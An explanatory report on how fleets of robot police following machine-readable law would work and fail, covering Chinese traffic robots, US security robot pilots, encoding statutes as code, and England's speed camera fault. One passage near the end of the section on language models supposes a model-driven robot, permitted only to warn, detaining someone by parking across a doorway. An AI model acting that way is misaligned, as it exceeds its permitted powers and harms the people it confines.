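# Robot police that follow programmed law without human oversight: how they would work and how they would fail

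## What a fleet of robot enforcers would be, and what police robots do today

A robot enforcer is a machine that detects a breach of the law and acts on it in the name of a public authority, whether with a warning, a fine, detention or force. A fleet is all the robot enforcers that share the same software, rules and central server. In the fullest version of the idea, no human approves any machine's actions. Each unit follows one store of machine-readable law, the central rule base, so whoever edits it changes how every unit behaves. As of October 2026, no police force is publicly known to run such a fleet. Several of its parts are in daily use, however, and their record is the best available guide to how a whole fleet would behave.

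*Regulating Police Robots*, by the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, uses a common definition of a robot as a mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and then acts on the world. This definition covers remote-controlled drones and self-driving cars as well as humanoid police robots.

A fleet built on this pattern needs sensors, such as cameras, radar and microphones. Decision software turns the sensor readings into a finding that a particular person did a particular thing, then selects a response. The software applies the law stored in the central rule base. The units might act through a loudspeaker, a connection to the fines office, a mechanical arm or a weapon. A data link carries new rules and software to the units and brings their records back.

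The robots share a data link and a set of rules, so a mistake in the rules affects the whole fleet. Two human officers can read the same statute differently, and one officer's mistake mostly stays with that officer. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) gives a rough example of the difference, using an official with an unconscious prejudice about eyebrows. At twelve cases a day and 250 working days a year, that official handles about 3,000 people a year. If software with the same prejudice serves thirty offices of ten officials each, it affects up to 900,000 people a year, and none of them can avoid it by going to another desk. The paper calls the first "retail bias" and the second "wholesale bias". Shared rules also make it easier to fix a mistake, since correcting a bad rule corrects it for the whole fleet.

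### One red light, from start to finish

For example, a cyclist rides through a red light at a junction where a robot enforcer stands. The robot's camera detects a moving object, and its software labels the object a bicycle and tracks it from frame to frame. A feed from the traffic signals shows when the light changed. The software compares the front wheel's position with the state of the light and finds that the wheel crossed the stop line two seconds after the light turned red.

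To determine whether this physical description amounts to an offence, the software checks it against the unit's copy of the central rule base, which must contain the prohibition, the vehicles it covers and its exceptions. For example, cyclists may be allowed to turn on red at a particular junction, or a police officer may be waving traffic through. If no exception applies, the software registers a breach.

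The unit then has to identify the rider, which is harder with a bicycle than with a car because most places do not require bicycles to carry number plates. It must either stop the rider and ask for a name or match the rider's face against a database. Isaacs and colleagues note that some police robots already have facial recognition. The rider may keep going, and a fleet that can issue fines but not detain people can then do nothing more. If it can also detain people, it must determine how much force a traffic offence justifies.

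If the cyclist stops, the software issues the warning or fine that the rule base sets for a first offence. It then uploads the video, the time and place, and the version of the rule in force at that moment. The server files this record, collects any fine and receives any appeal.

### Who approves what

A human could be involved at almost any point in that sequence. With a human in the loop, an officer looks at the clip and approves the fine before the cyclist gets it. With a human on the loop, the fine goes out without approval, but an officer watching the unit's feed can cancel it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the decision, and the first person to look at the evidence may be whoever reads the cyclist's appeal.

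This is different from how much of the driving a machine does for itself, which is also called autonomy. Isaacs and colleagues describe a spectrum of this second kind. Operators steer most bomb-disposal robots by remote control, sometimes with help from software that avoids collisions or closes a gripper. With more autonomy, an operator sends a robot to a location, monitors its progress and overrides it when necessary. At the highest level, the operator sets only a general goal, and some robots patrol with no human supervision. A single robot can work in all of these ways on different tasks.

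A robot that can drive itself does not necessarily decide whether somebody has broken the law. It may plan its own route around a car park all night and have no more legal authority than a camera on a lamp post. In some places, a stationary speed camera triggers a penalty that no human reviews. News reports about "autonomous" police robots usually mean that the robots drive themselves, but for a fleet of robot enforcers, who makes the legal decision matters more.

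### What China has deployed

The nearest thing to a fleet in public service is in Hangzhou, in eastern China, where the traffic police put 15 robots on duty on 1 May 2026. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes wheeled robots that are 1.88 metres tall, weigh 98 kilograms and were built by the local firm SUPCON Information. They use cameras, radar and an onboard computer to identify riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles that stop over marked lines and pedestrians who cross against the signals.

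When the software detects one of these, the robot speaks to the offender, identifying the person by clothing. In an example from People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), a robot asked a man in black to move back behind the stop line, and he did. If the offender ignores three reminders, the system stores the evidence and sends it to an early-warning centre at the city's traffic police. Popa's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026) reports that a human there decides what happens next. The robots do not issue fines or detain anyone. Popa adds, without citing a statute, that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also says the robots at major junctions support law enforcement.

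Human involvement in Hangzhou therefore depends on the act. A human is in the loop for penalties, but at most on the loop for spoken warnings. Police teams can monitor and dispatch the robots from a central platform, but no officer approves a warning before the loudspeaker plays it. Warnings do no more than embarrass the rider, but they are still acts of enforcement, and the robots issue them in very large numbers.

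The figures for the squad's work and its effects are self-reported. *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次* (盛 and 李, 2026) gives the Hangzhou traffic police's count of more than 230,000 warnings in a little over four months, or roughly 110 to 125 a day for each robot. The police also claim that the robots have cut the load on officers at the main junctions by 30 to 50 per cent in peak hours (LaPresse, 2026). In August, SUPCON reported 170,000 warnings and a fall of more than 40 per cent in monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line crossing. Reuters could not verify the company's numbers, and the traffic police did not answer its request for comment.

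There are reasons to be cautious about all of these figures. In late June People's Daily reported 25,000 warnings over 647.7 hours of service. That is about 43 hours for each of the 15 robots, or five days at the eight to nine hours a day that officials cite. Either the count covers only the opening holiday or the robots spent far less time on duty in their first weeks than officials suggest. The number of warnings also doesn't show how many were deserved.

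In September the whole squad received an upgrade. 骆 and 李 (2026), in *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*, list a microphone that filters out street noise, a new language model for answering tourists, and better self-navigation. The robots used to face a fixed direction and could cover only one side of a junction, but they can now turn, plan a route between posts, stop for obstacles and obey the lights at crossings. The upgrade changed how the whole group behaved, as an update would in a fleet, although 骆 and 李 do not explain how the new software reached the robots. The improvements they list are to conversation and movement, and gave the robots no new legal power.

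SUPCON says nearly 50 of its robots now work in about eight cities, and it expects close to 200 by the end of the year. Elsewhere in China, Xinhua reports traffic robots in Kashgar and Ordos.

A humanoid traffic robot began working on 6 March on a platform in the middle of a junction in Shenzhen's Bantian area, according to Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026). It makes the standard hand signals in time with the lights, and it whistles and gestures at riders without helmets. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) reports that it works with no human traffic police on site.

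By July the Bantian police had also opened a robot police station. Its equipment includes humanoid, wheeled and four-legged robots, drones, driverless patrol cars and smart glasses, according to *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同* (解 and 全, 2026). The machines patrol by themselves, flag abnormal behaviour and help look for missing people. But commanders watch live video from the machines on a large screen and send orders through a dispatch platform that also serves human officers. Foreign outlets reported the story in September, partly from social media posts. NDTV Profit (2026) cites the authorities as saying that the robots assist officers and do not replace them.

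### What happened in the United States

American experience is longer and much less encouraging. Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, searched news coverage and contacted contract holders, and found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 have ended. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, the partner edition of that investigation, describes the cases, and NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) repeats the count. The list includes police, city and private customers, so it covers robot guards more than robot police.

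Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, had most of the contracts and most of the cancellations. New York placed one of its robots in the Times Square subway station and let the pilot expire in 2024. Dublin, Ohio, ended a planned two-year trial in a park after less than ten months; the robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. In a one-month test at San Antonio's airport, the robot struggled to scan badges, find its way around and respond to door alarms. Knightscope has since bought a company that supplies human guards and plans to sell robots and guards together.

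Three robots in Salem, Oregon, built by another maker, Daxbot, came closer to law enforcement. They patrolled a downtown parking garage to deter trespassers, recorded number plates, photographed vehicles that broke the garage's rules and shared the data with police, much as the Hangzhou robots do. The city ended the pilot in April for lack of money. Complaints about the garage have fallen sharply since, but a police sergeant could not say whether the cause was traffic-calming measures or a lingering effect of the robots.

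No robot in 404 Media's account imposed a penalty. Dublin and San Antonio gave up their robots because the machines did not do the job well enough, and Salem cited a lack of funds. New York's leaders did not explain why they let the Times Square pilot lapse. The city's police department had ended its lease of a Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that automated decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can fail badly in situations their training data didn't cover. Such situations are more common in a park at night than at a stop line, which may be part of why traffic robots are spreading while patrol robots are not. Government support and a simpler job description surely count as well.

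### The speed camera comes closest

The best existing example of legal autonomy is the speed camera, which is much older than any of these robots. A fixed camera measures a car's speed by radar or by sensors in the road. An average-speed system photographs the number plate at two points and divides the distance between them by the time taken. On a road with a 50 mph limit and cameras a mile apart, a driver who keeps to the limit takes at least 72 seconds to travel between them, so any shorter time is evidence of an offence.

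Software then reads the plate, finds the registered keeper in the vehicle database and generates a notice. Some legal systems hold the keeper responsible for the fine or require the keeper to name the driver, so nobody has to identify the driver from the photograph. Where the law also allows notices to go out without individual review, detection, identification and penalty require almost no human involvement. Other places use the same equipment, but their law requires an officer to check each photograph first.

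Speed enforcement can be automated because the limit is a number, vehicles have number plates, and penalties can be sent by post. A cyclist who runs a red light breaks a clear rule but has no number plate that would let police post a penalty, and for a person shouting in the street, even the rule may be unclear. Automated speed enforcement can still go wrong, as it did in England when variable speed cameras stopped matching the signs that displayed the limit.

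Existing machines can already do much of what the imagined fleet would do. Sensors on the street detect a few visible offences, and robots move between posts and warn people without an officer's approval. Machines send records to a police centre every day, and automated systems routinely fine drivers. The central rule base is missing, as is a mobile robot that fines or detains people without an officer's decision. The Hangzhou robots recognise a short list of offences, and nothing in the accounts by People's Daily or AsiaOne suggests that they draw on a wider store of law. Police have rarely used armed robots, and in the best-known case, in Dallas in 2016, officers made the decision to kill.

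The local government in Bantian has said that its police robot trials may expand to include alcohol checkpoints, first response to accidents and evidence collection.

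## Writing law as instructions a machine can follow

A robot enforcer can fine a cyclist for running a red light only if someone has already turned traffic law into instructions that software can run. Statutes leave many questions of law open because legislatures expect police officers, lawyers and judges to settle them. A programmer has to settle them in advance, and every robot in the fleet then applies the same answers.

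### From statute to code

The invented rule "no vehicles in the park" is a good one to practise on. In 1958, H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller used it to debate whether the words of a rule or its purpose should settle a case. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) calls it a centrepiece of legal theory. Suppose a city wants a robot to enforce it at the park gate.

The programmer first chooses the operative text, meaning the words that create the duty. A ban on vehicles may be one line long, but a national traffic act may exempt ambulances, a council order may let vans in for the summer fair, and a court may have ruled on electric scooters. If the programmer misses one of these, the robot will enforce a rule that differs from the actual law.

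In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues asked 15 small teams to turn a passage of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that advises people on their debts. Most of the computer scientists looked up words from the statute on Google. One searched for "dependents", found pages about tax law and looked no further, not knowing that bankruptcy law defines the word differently. Computer scientists also often pasted text from law firms' blogs and similar pages into their code. The paper also cites a benefits system in Colorado that asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in none of the legal texts the system was based on.

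The programmer next has to define "vehicle". A car is a vehicle, but the programmer also has to decide whether bicycles, mobility scooters and children's pedal cars count. The best-known hard case is a truck that stands in the park as a war memorial. It is a vehicle by any ordinary definition. A park keeper would ignore it because it endangers nobody, but the robot will keep reporting it unless the programmer thought to exempt memorials.

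Definitions also have to refer to something the machine can measure, which is rarely exactly what the legislature meant. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow. The car might record a proper stop because its wheels had stopped turning.

Rules and exceptions then need an order of priority. An ambulance may enter the park on an emergency call, but perhaps not to take a short cut back to the depot, so the exception has its own exception. The teams that Escher and colleagues studied also had trouble with this. Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the passage they worked on lists some that survive, including child support, debts from fraud, and student loans unless repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship". Courts consider each debt separately, but several teams concluded that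 a fraudster could escape all debts by taking out a student loan. One programmer admitted that this "doesn't seem right" but thought the text required it.

The programmer must also set thresholds. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. In Modesto, California, police officer Steve Silva checked every case from the city's red-light cameras and rejected about 20 per cent. In some, the picture was poor or a large vehicle hid the line. He told a reporter, quoted by Hartzog and colleagues, that others were "just real close". For a robot, someone must define "real close" in centimetres or tenths of a second, and that person decides which drivers are fined.

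The programmer has to decide what counts as one offence. If a van drives laps for ten minutes in a park that bans vehicles, it may have broken the ban once, once per lap, or once per frame of video. This question seldom comes up with a human officer, who ends the offence by stopping the van and writes one ticket, but it comes up in every case with a sensor that records continuously.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

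Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti tested what happens when different people make these choices. They presented the results in 2013 as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, later a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. They picked the speed limit because it looks like the easiest law to automate, since a driver is either over the limit or not.

The team took speed readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and created a realistic set of speed limits to go with them. Working alone, each of 52 programmers had two weeks to write a program that found the violations in the data and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy.

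The researchers gave the groups different instructions. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They wrote a detailed specification for the third group, had a computer scientist and an attorney check it for accuracy, and explained it aloud.

All 52 programmers worked with the same speeds and speed limits. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post about the experiment, their results ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. In their 2015 article, Hartzog and colleagues put the maximum at more than 500 tickets for a one-hour trip, or about one every seven seconds. At most two police cars watched that route on any given day, and often none did.

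A made-up example with smaller numbers shows where such a spread comes from. A driver on a 50 mph road speeds three times, for five, four and then three seconds. A sensor that takes one reading a second records twelve readings over the limit, all between 51 and 54 mph.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading over the limit | 12 |
| Each unbroken run over the limit | 3 |
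| Each run of at least four seconds | 2 |
| Any speeding during the journey | 1 |
| Only speeds at least 5 mph over the limit | 0 |

At $100 a ticket, the driver owes between nothing and $1,200, depending on the program. Most of these programs are compatible with a statute that forbids driving above the posted speed, and arguably all of them are if police have always tolerated small excesses. If the city replaces its sensor with one that takes ten readings a second, the strictest program issues about 120 tickets for the same twelve seconds of driving.

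Programmers who followed the letter of the law tended to produce programs that issued far more tickets than an officer would. According to Ars Technica, most police allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they act. The commute data also supports some tolerance, because the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it. A strict program would therefore fine a driver who was doing everything possible to comply.

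Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the presentation, adds that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. All but one said no, and she agreed only if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

The variation was between programs, and a fleet runs only one, so it would ticket every driver by the same rules, which human officers cannot promise to do. But those rules would depend on which programmer got the job, and drivers might never learn that the law allowed a milder reading.

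As a partial remedy, Shay and colleagues suggest that the legislature or the enforcement body issue a software specification and rigorously test the resulting programs. At the conference they also proposed a standards organisation for automated enforcement, with code that anyone can examine. A specification still contains the same choices about tolerance and repeat offences, but a public body makes them and voters can see what it chose.

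### Would experts do better?

West Point students have no legal training, so the spread in their results may not be typical of professionals, but experienced coders have also disagreed about how to encode law. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. They used a formal notation for duties and permissions that allows one rule to override another. Depending on the comparison, between 0 and 10 per cent of their terms matched exactly, and none of their rules did. When matches were judged by meaning instead of form, the coders agreed on about half of the terms and 3 per cent of the rules.

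Two encodings can look different and still give the same verdict in most cases, so a 3 per cent match doesn't mean that 97 per cent of fines would change. But with so little overlap, nobody can check one coder's work just by comparing it with another's. There may be no correct version to compare it with either. The paper points out that only a court can give an authoritative interpretation, and that courts interpret only the provisions that somebody has litigated.

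Escher and colleagues tested another common proposal, which is to put a lawyer on the team. Nine of their 15 teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The teams with a law student still mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and applied the law too harshly. Participants did not notice the errors in their own tools.

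Part of the trouble was that the computer scientists and the law students saw the task differently. The computer scientists found it simple, and one called the five hours available "overkill", while the law students found it complex and worried about running out of time. The computer scientists spent a median of about seven minutes reading about the law online, compared with about 31 minutes for the law students.

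These were students in a single session, and no team took more than four and a half hours. Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. A police contractor would presumably take months and employ better lawyers. But Escher and colleagues also cite research showing that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids.

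### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit a rule because it fixes the answer in advance. A standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves the answer to somebody's judgement of the facts. The 52 programmers disagreed about a rule, and standards are harder to program. Street policing depends heavily on standards, including "disorderly" conduct and the legal tests for police force.

US judges, for example, have developed two competing tests for the "undue hardship" standard. Most federal appeals circuits follow the one that requires debtors to prove that they can't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying their student loans, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made good-faith efforts to pay. Under the other, more lenient test, the judge considers the debtor's resources, necessary expenses, and "any other relevant facts and circumstances".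 A programmer can write a form that asks for income and rent but can't list in advance every other fact that might be relevant.

Programmers usually deal with a standard by replacing it with a rule. A ban on "unreasonable noise" might become a ban on anything over 70 decibels after 11 p.m. The new rule is clear, and a robot can enforce it with a microphone. But it also bans shouting for help, and it allows a quieter engine to run under a bedroom window all night. Programmers could add exceptions for both cases. However, people judge reasonableness by looking at the whole situation, including features that nobody expected to matter, so the list of exceptions has no natural end.

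Intent is a different difficulty because no sensor can measure it. If a traveller picks up a stranger's black suitcase at a station, the video looks the same whether the traveller is stealing it or has mistaken it for their own. An officer would ask questions, look for a luggage tag and watch how the traveller reacted. A robot could be equipped to do some of this, but it would still be inferring a state of mind from outward signs.

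Many traffic laws impose strict liability, which means the act alone is an offence, whatever the driver intended. This helps explain why automated enforcement started with speeding and red lights. Robohub reports that Hartzog and Conti doubted whether laws that depend on culpability could be automated at all.

Necessity is a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. Hartzog and colleagues mention a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital, and a person under a restraining order whose only way home crosses a bridge inside the forbidden area. A programmer could write an exception for each case, but the defence exists for emergencies that nobody listed, and it requires comparing two harms. The robot may be able to see only one of them, for example if its camera records the speeding car but not the patient on the back seat.

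There is a good case for rewriting some standards as rules anyway, because people can then know in advance what they may do, and a prejudiced officer has less room to treat them differently. Legislatures often do this, for instance when they set a blood-alcohol limit alongside a ban on driving while impaired. A contractor who picks 70 decibels to get the software working makes the same kind of decision, but without a legislature's public debate and vote.

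### Where rules as code works

In an approach called "rules as code", governments and researchers try to produce a machine-readable version of the law, ideally while drafting the text itself. The approach has made the most progress in tax and benefits.

*Programming Languages and Law* (2022), by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code. Its designers set out to follow the tax code section by section and clause by clause, so that a program reaches its result in the same way as the law does. The language is clean enough for mathematicians to prove things about programs written in it. Such a proof can rule out certain errors for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

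In Catala, a programming language for law in general, programmers write each piece of code beside the passage of law it implements, so lawyers can read the two together. Programmers can also write a general rule first and attach exceptions to it, much as legislators do.

*Catala* (2021) reports a small study in which the language's designers tested whether lawyers could read its code. The lawyers took a two-hour course and then examined code containing a deliberate mistake. In the second round, seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of those seven spotted the mistake. The paper calls this very encouraging after so little training, but concedes that the study lacked scientific rigour. For a fleet of police robots, the other five matter more, because they were willing to vouch for code that was wrong.

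Many of the remaining lawyers in that round answered no. The designers think this was because the lawyers were French and the code implemented US tax law. They expect lawyers who know the relevant law and have basic training in Catala to become confident enough to certify the code. That is plausible, but the five who missed the bug were already confident.

Tax and benefits suit this approach partly because much of the law is already arithmetic. People also enter the inputs, such as income and number of children, on a form and can correct them, and an official can recalculate the result and refund money. Software makers still exercise judgement. Harry Surden, a law professor who moderated the 2013 session, said that tax-preparation programs such as TurboTax contain many design decisions that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

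None of these advantages holds on the street. A robot enforcer has no form to work from, so it must produce its own inputs from video and sound. If its software mistakes a wheelchair for a scooter, a scooter ban correctly coded in Catala will still be applied to the wheelchair. Much of the law is also written as standards rather than precise rules. And if the robot stops or restrains someone, a later correction can't give back the lost time or undo an injury.

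Legislatures could still write some laws precisely enough for a machine to follow. They could settle the speeding example with one sentence that counts an unbroken period above the limit as one offence and sets a tolerance. They could do the same for parking, permits and licensing hours. Grimmelmann argues that some, but not all, legal rules should become more formal, and that legal drafting should become more like software development. It would be sensible to limit a fleet's automatic penalties to laws that a legislature has prepared in this way.

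### Giving the law to a language model

A city could give the statute's text to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead of translating it. The robot would send the model the relevant law along with its camera images or a description of the scene, and the model would return a finding and perhaps an explanation. Nobody would have to define "vehicle" in advance. A capable model may well correctly classify the war memorial as something the ban was never meant to cover, because its training text contains a great deal of legal argument, including the debate about that truck.

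This removes the hardest part of the programmer's job but makes the legal choices less visible. The engineers who train and instruct the model still decide, even if they never discuss it, how it interprets statutes, such as by sticking to the words or following the legislature's purpose. The legal scholar William Eskridge argued in 1987 that courts should interpret statutes "dynamically", in light of present social, political and legal conditions. A police model built on that principle could change what counts as an offence without any vote, while one built on the strict wording would again report the memorial.

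Different interpreters can also read the same instruction differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, has not treated this variation as a separate subject. Legal theorists have studied it for decades. Two robots in a fleet could interpret an instruction differently even if they run the same model. If one sees an electric scooter from the side and the other from behind, their descriptions could differ by a few words, and their findings might differ too. Ordinary code gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an engineer can trace any answer to a particular line.

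Language models have an advantage over human interpreters because researchers can test them as often as they like. The same 2025 paper suggests that AI methods could therefore revive a line of work in legal theory. From the 1980s on, political scientists built formal models of how legislatures, agencies and courts shape the reading of statutes, but it was hard to vary the conditions across enough cases to study them.

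A police authority could use the same idea to test a model before buying anything. It could present one invented incident ten thousand times, changing the suspect's clothing, age or accent, and look for changes in the finding that the law doesn't justify. Police academies can't test recruits this way. The test would still need an answer key, and on questions that courts have not settled, the key would be only the opinion of whoever wrote it. The score on those questions would measure how often the model's answers match that person's.

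A more cautious design has the language model translate the statute into ordinary code, which people check, and the robots run only the checked version. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) takes this approach to translation, using the programming language Python. Its method needs only a small set of worked examples, whereas older methods needed large collections of hand-labelled text. The output links each legal provision to its code, so compliance officers can inspect it, run tests and correct details.

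The paper acknowledges that the code is a structured abstraction of the legal text, not a full equivalent. This approach would save a police authority time on speed limits and parking. It wouldn't help with a word like "reasonable", because the code would still have to define it. The people checking the code would also have the same task as the lawyers in the Catala study, where five of the seven who vouched for the code had missed the planted mistake.

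A model might interpret the law perfectly and still disobey it, including the parts that limit the robot's own powers. A robot permitted only to warn people must not start blocking their way, even if it calculates that blocking works better.

Ordinary code makes it fairly easy to restrict a robot to permitted actions, because a program with no instruction to detain anyone cannot decide to do so. But a language model that controls a robot's movements can combine permitted actions in ways its designers never considered, such as parking the robot across a doorway to keep someone inside. A city that used such a model would need limits outside it, like a separate program that blocks forbidden movements or a robot built without arms.

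## Keeping every machine's copy of the law up to date

A correct translation of a law becomes outdated when the law changes, such as when Parliament amends a statute, a court reads a word more narrowly, or a council closes a street for the afternoon. Human officers hear about such changes in briefings and bulletins, but a central server could update a whole fleet of robots in seconds. That speed makes real-time law practical. Real-time law consists of legal rules that an authority sends to machines, and sometimes to citizens, and that can change from one moment to the next.

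### What a robot needs to know before it issues a fine

Suppose a council bans cycling on Market Street from noon until 6 p.m. on the day of a street festival. Five seconds after noon, a robot enforcer at the east end of the street detects a woman riding past.

The robot needs the current version of the order, because the council may have amended it twice that week. It needs the exact boundary of the ban and the cyclist's position, not just its own. Its clock has to agree with the server's, or the five-second interval will be unreliable. It also needs evidence that the cyclist could have known about the ban, such as a record that an electronic sign was already lit when she reached it.

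This last item is the hardest, because it depends on the cyclist as well as the rule. If she passed the sign ten seconds before it lit up, she had no chance to read it, but a rider 15 seconds behind her did. For a short while after every change, the robot may have to treat two people on the same street differently.

Each unit should also record when each rule took effect and when the unit received it. Say the festival ends early and the council lifts the ban at 4 p.m., but the robot doesn't get the update until 4:10. The council can use the two times to identify and cancel every fine from those ten minutes, which would otherwise look the same as the valid ones.

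### Ways to enforce the wrong rule

A robot that receives an update late will punish people for breaking a ban that has been lifted, or let offenders go when the ban is new. To avoid wrongful punishment, a fleet could apply the more lenient version of a rule for a short time after each change. This would suit a cycling ban better than a sudden road closure ordered by the fire service because of a gas leak, although even then a robot could warn people away without fining them.

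A lost connection is harder to handle, because the robot receives nothing from the server both when the law hasn't changed and when an update has failed to arrive. Engineers can give each copy of a rule an expiry time and have the server renew it every minute or so. If the renewals stop, the copy expires and the robot gives only warnings under that rule, not fines. Anyone who can jam the signal can therefore stop the fines. A longer expiry time makes jamming less effective but also lets a disconnected robot enforce an old rule for longer.

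A clerical mistake can put a boundary in the wrong place, for example if someone draws a zone across a whole road when the order covers only the pavement. The robot may also misjudge a position, because satellite positioning can be several metres out among tall buildings. A pavement may be only two metres wide. The council could tell robots not to issue fines close to a boundary, but in a small zone that might exempt most of the area.

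While an update is spreading, two versions of the law may be in force at once, so one robot could let a cyclist through while another on the same street fines her. To prevent this, engineers can send the new rule in advance with a start time, wait for every robot to confirm receipt, and have them all switch at the same second. This works for planned changes, such as temporary rules for a festival, but not for urgent ones, such as those needed after a motorway crash, which can't be sent in advance.

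Even a perfectly coordinated fleet can enforce a new rule before people have been told about it. If every robot switches to the rule at noon but the signs don't light up until 12:05, any fine issued under it in those five minutes is unfair. Phone alerts would help some people, but not a visitor whose phone is dead.

### The English speed camera fault

On some of England's busiest roads, speed limit signs and the cameras that enforce them were out of sync for at least four years. A traffic management system called MIDAS automatically changes the limit on the electronic signs as traffic builds up or clears. A separate camera system, HADECS3X, detects drivers who exceed the limit. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs the roads, bought the cameras from Verra Mobility. The police decide whether to act on the cameras' evidence.

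Under the regulations for these variable limits, drivers must obey the limit on the sign as they pass it or the limit it showed ten seconds earlier, whichever is higher. A driver who passes the sign within ten seconds of a reduction may therefore still follow the old limit, while an increase applies at once.

The cameras sometimes lagged behind changes to the speed limit. Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* reports that they needed about 17.33 seconds to register a new limit. If the limit changed and then changed back within that time, a camera could go on using an outdated value. The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped* gives a delay of around ten seconds.

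The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* describes a driver travelling at 40 mph under a 40 mph limit. The sign changes to 50 and the driver speeds up to 50, but the camera hasn't received the new limit and records an offence.

With a delay of ten seconds, a car at 60 mph (26.8 metres a second) travels about 270 metres under a limit that the sign no longer shows. With a delay of 17.33 seconds, it travels about 465 metres. On a four-lane carriageway with a car every two seconds in each lane, 20 cars would pass the camera in ten seconds, and any that had sped up to the new limit could appear to be speeding.

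Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* points out that the delay may also have let some drivers who really were speeding escape a fine just after a limit dropped, because the camera was still using the old, higher limit.

The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament on 16 December 2025, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, that the cameras had produced about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021. That is about one in 2,260 of the roughly 6 million total. However, most activations presumably happened when the limit had not just changed, so the risk of a false accusation in the seconds after a change must have been much higher than the average.

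The fault affected 154 cameras on about 10 per cent of England's motorway and major A-road network. According to Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction*, the affected cameras included every variable speed camera on smart motorways, the stretches where electronic signs and sensors manage traffic. The fault dated from a camera upgrade that began in 2019.

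### How the fault came to light

A driver's dashcam footage exposed a mismatch between the signs and a camera on the M5 motorway, after the driver was wrongly sent a notice of intended prosecution. Avon and Somerset Constabulary raised the case with National Highways on 25 January 2025, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused* (2026). Tracey Westall, who later led the official review, wrote that the problem might have stayed hidden without the footage. Police made the enforcement decisions but relied on National Highways for accurate data.

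National Highways at first thought the problem was confined to one place on the M5, and it did not inform the Department for Transport until 10 September. Ministers learned on 13 October that the fault was national. On 17 October, almost nine months after the first police query, National Highways told its supplier to stop sending variable speed data to the police. At the average rate since 2021, the cameras would have produced another 400 to 500 wrong activations in those months.

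The public found out two months later, when National Highways published *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) on 15 December. Lightwood said ministers had waited for an approved solution because an earlier announcement might have undermined confidence in enforcement and changed how people drove. The concern was reasonable, and by then the faulty data had stopped reaching the police. But the delay left people who had already accepted a wrongful penalty unaware that they could challenge it. Any authority running a fleet would be tempted to delay in the same way, since admitting a fault can reveal which laws the machines have stopped enforcing.

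The National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. According to Irwin Mitchell, forces cancelled over 36,000 speed awareness courses, which many drivers take instead of a fine and penalty points. That is almost 14 for every known wrong activation. They also dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Many of the drivers who benefited had probably been speeding.

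Most of the people the fault affected had taken a course, according to The Independent's *How motorists can claim money back if wrongly caught speeding*. The number wrongly prosecuted was thought to be in the low double digits, and a very small number had lost their licences. The government promised to refund fines and remove points, but other losses were harder to reverse. Lord Burnett, a former lord chief justice, told the House of Lords that points raise insurance premiums and that drivers may struggle to find out by how much.

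In January 2026 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, appointed Westall to lead what the government called an independent review, although Westall was a non-executive director of the transport department. The terms of reference, *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026), ruled out assigning blame or liability. The government published her report on 17 November 2026. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) repeats the Daily Mail's account that ministers had had the report since July.

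The review found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem sooner, a more useful finding than the error rate. Its reasons include poor use of data, wrong assumptions about the cause and scale, and "voices not heard". A police force had supplied a genuine example of the fault in January, but National Highways took most of a year to work out that the problem was not local.

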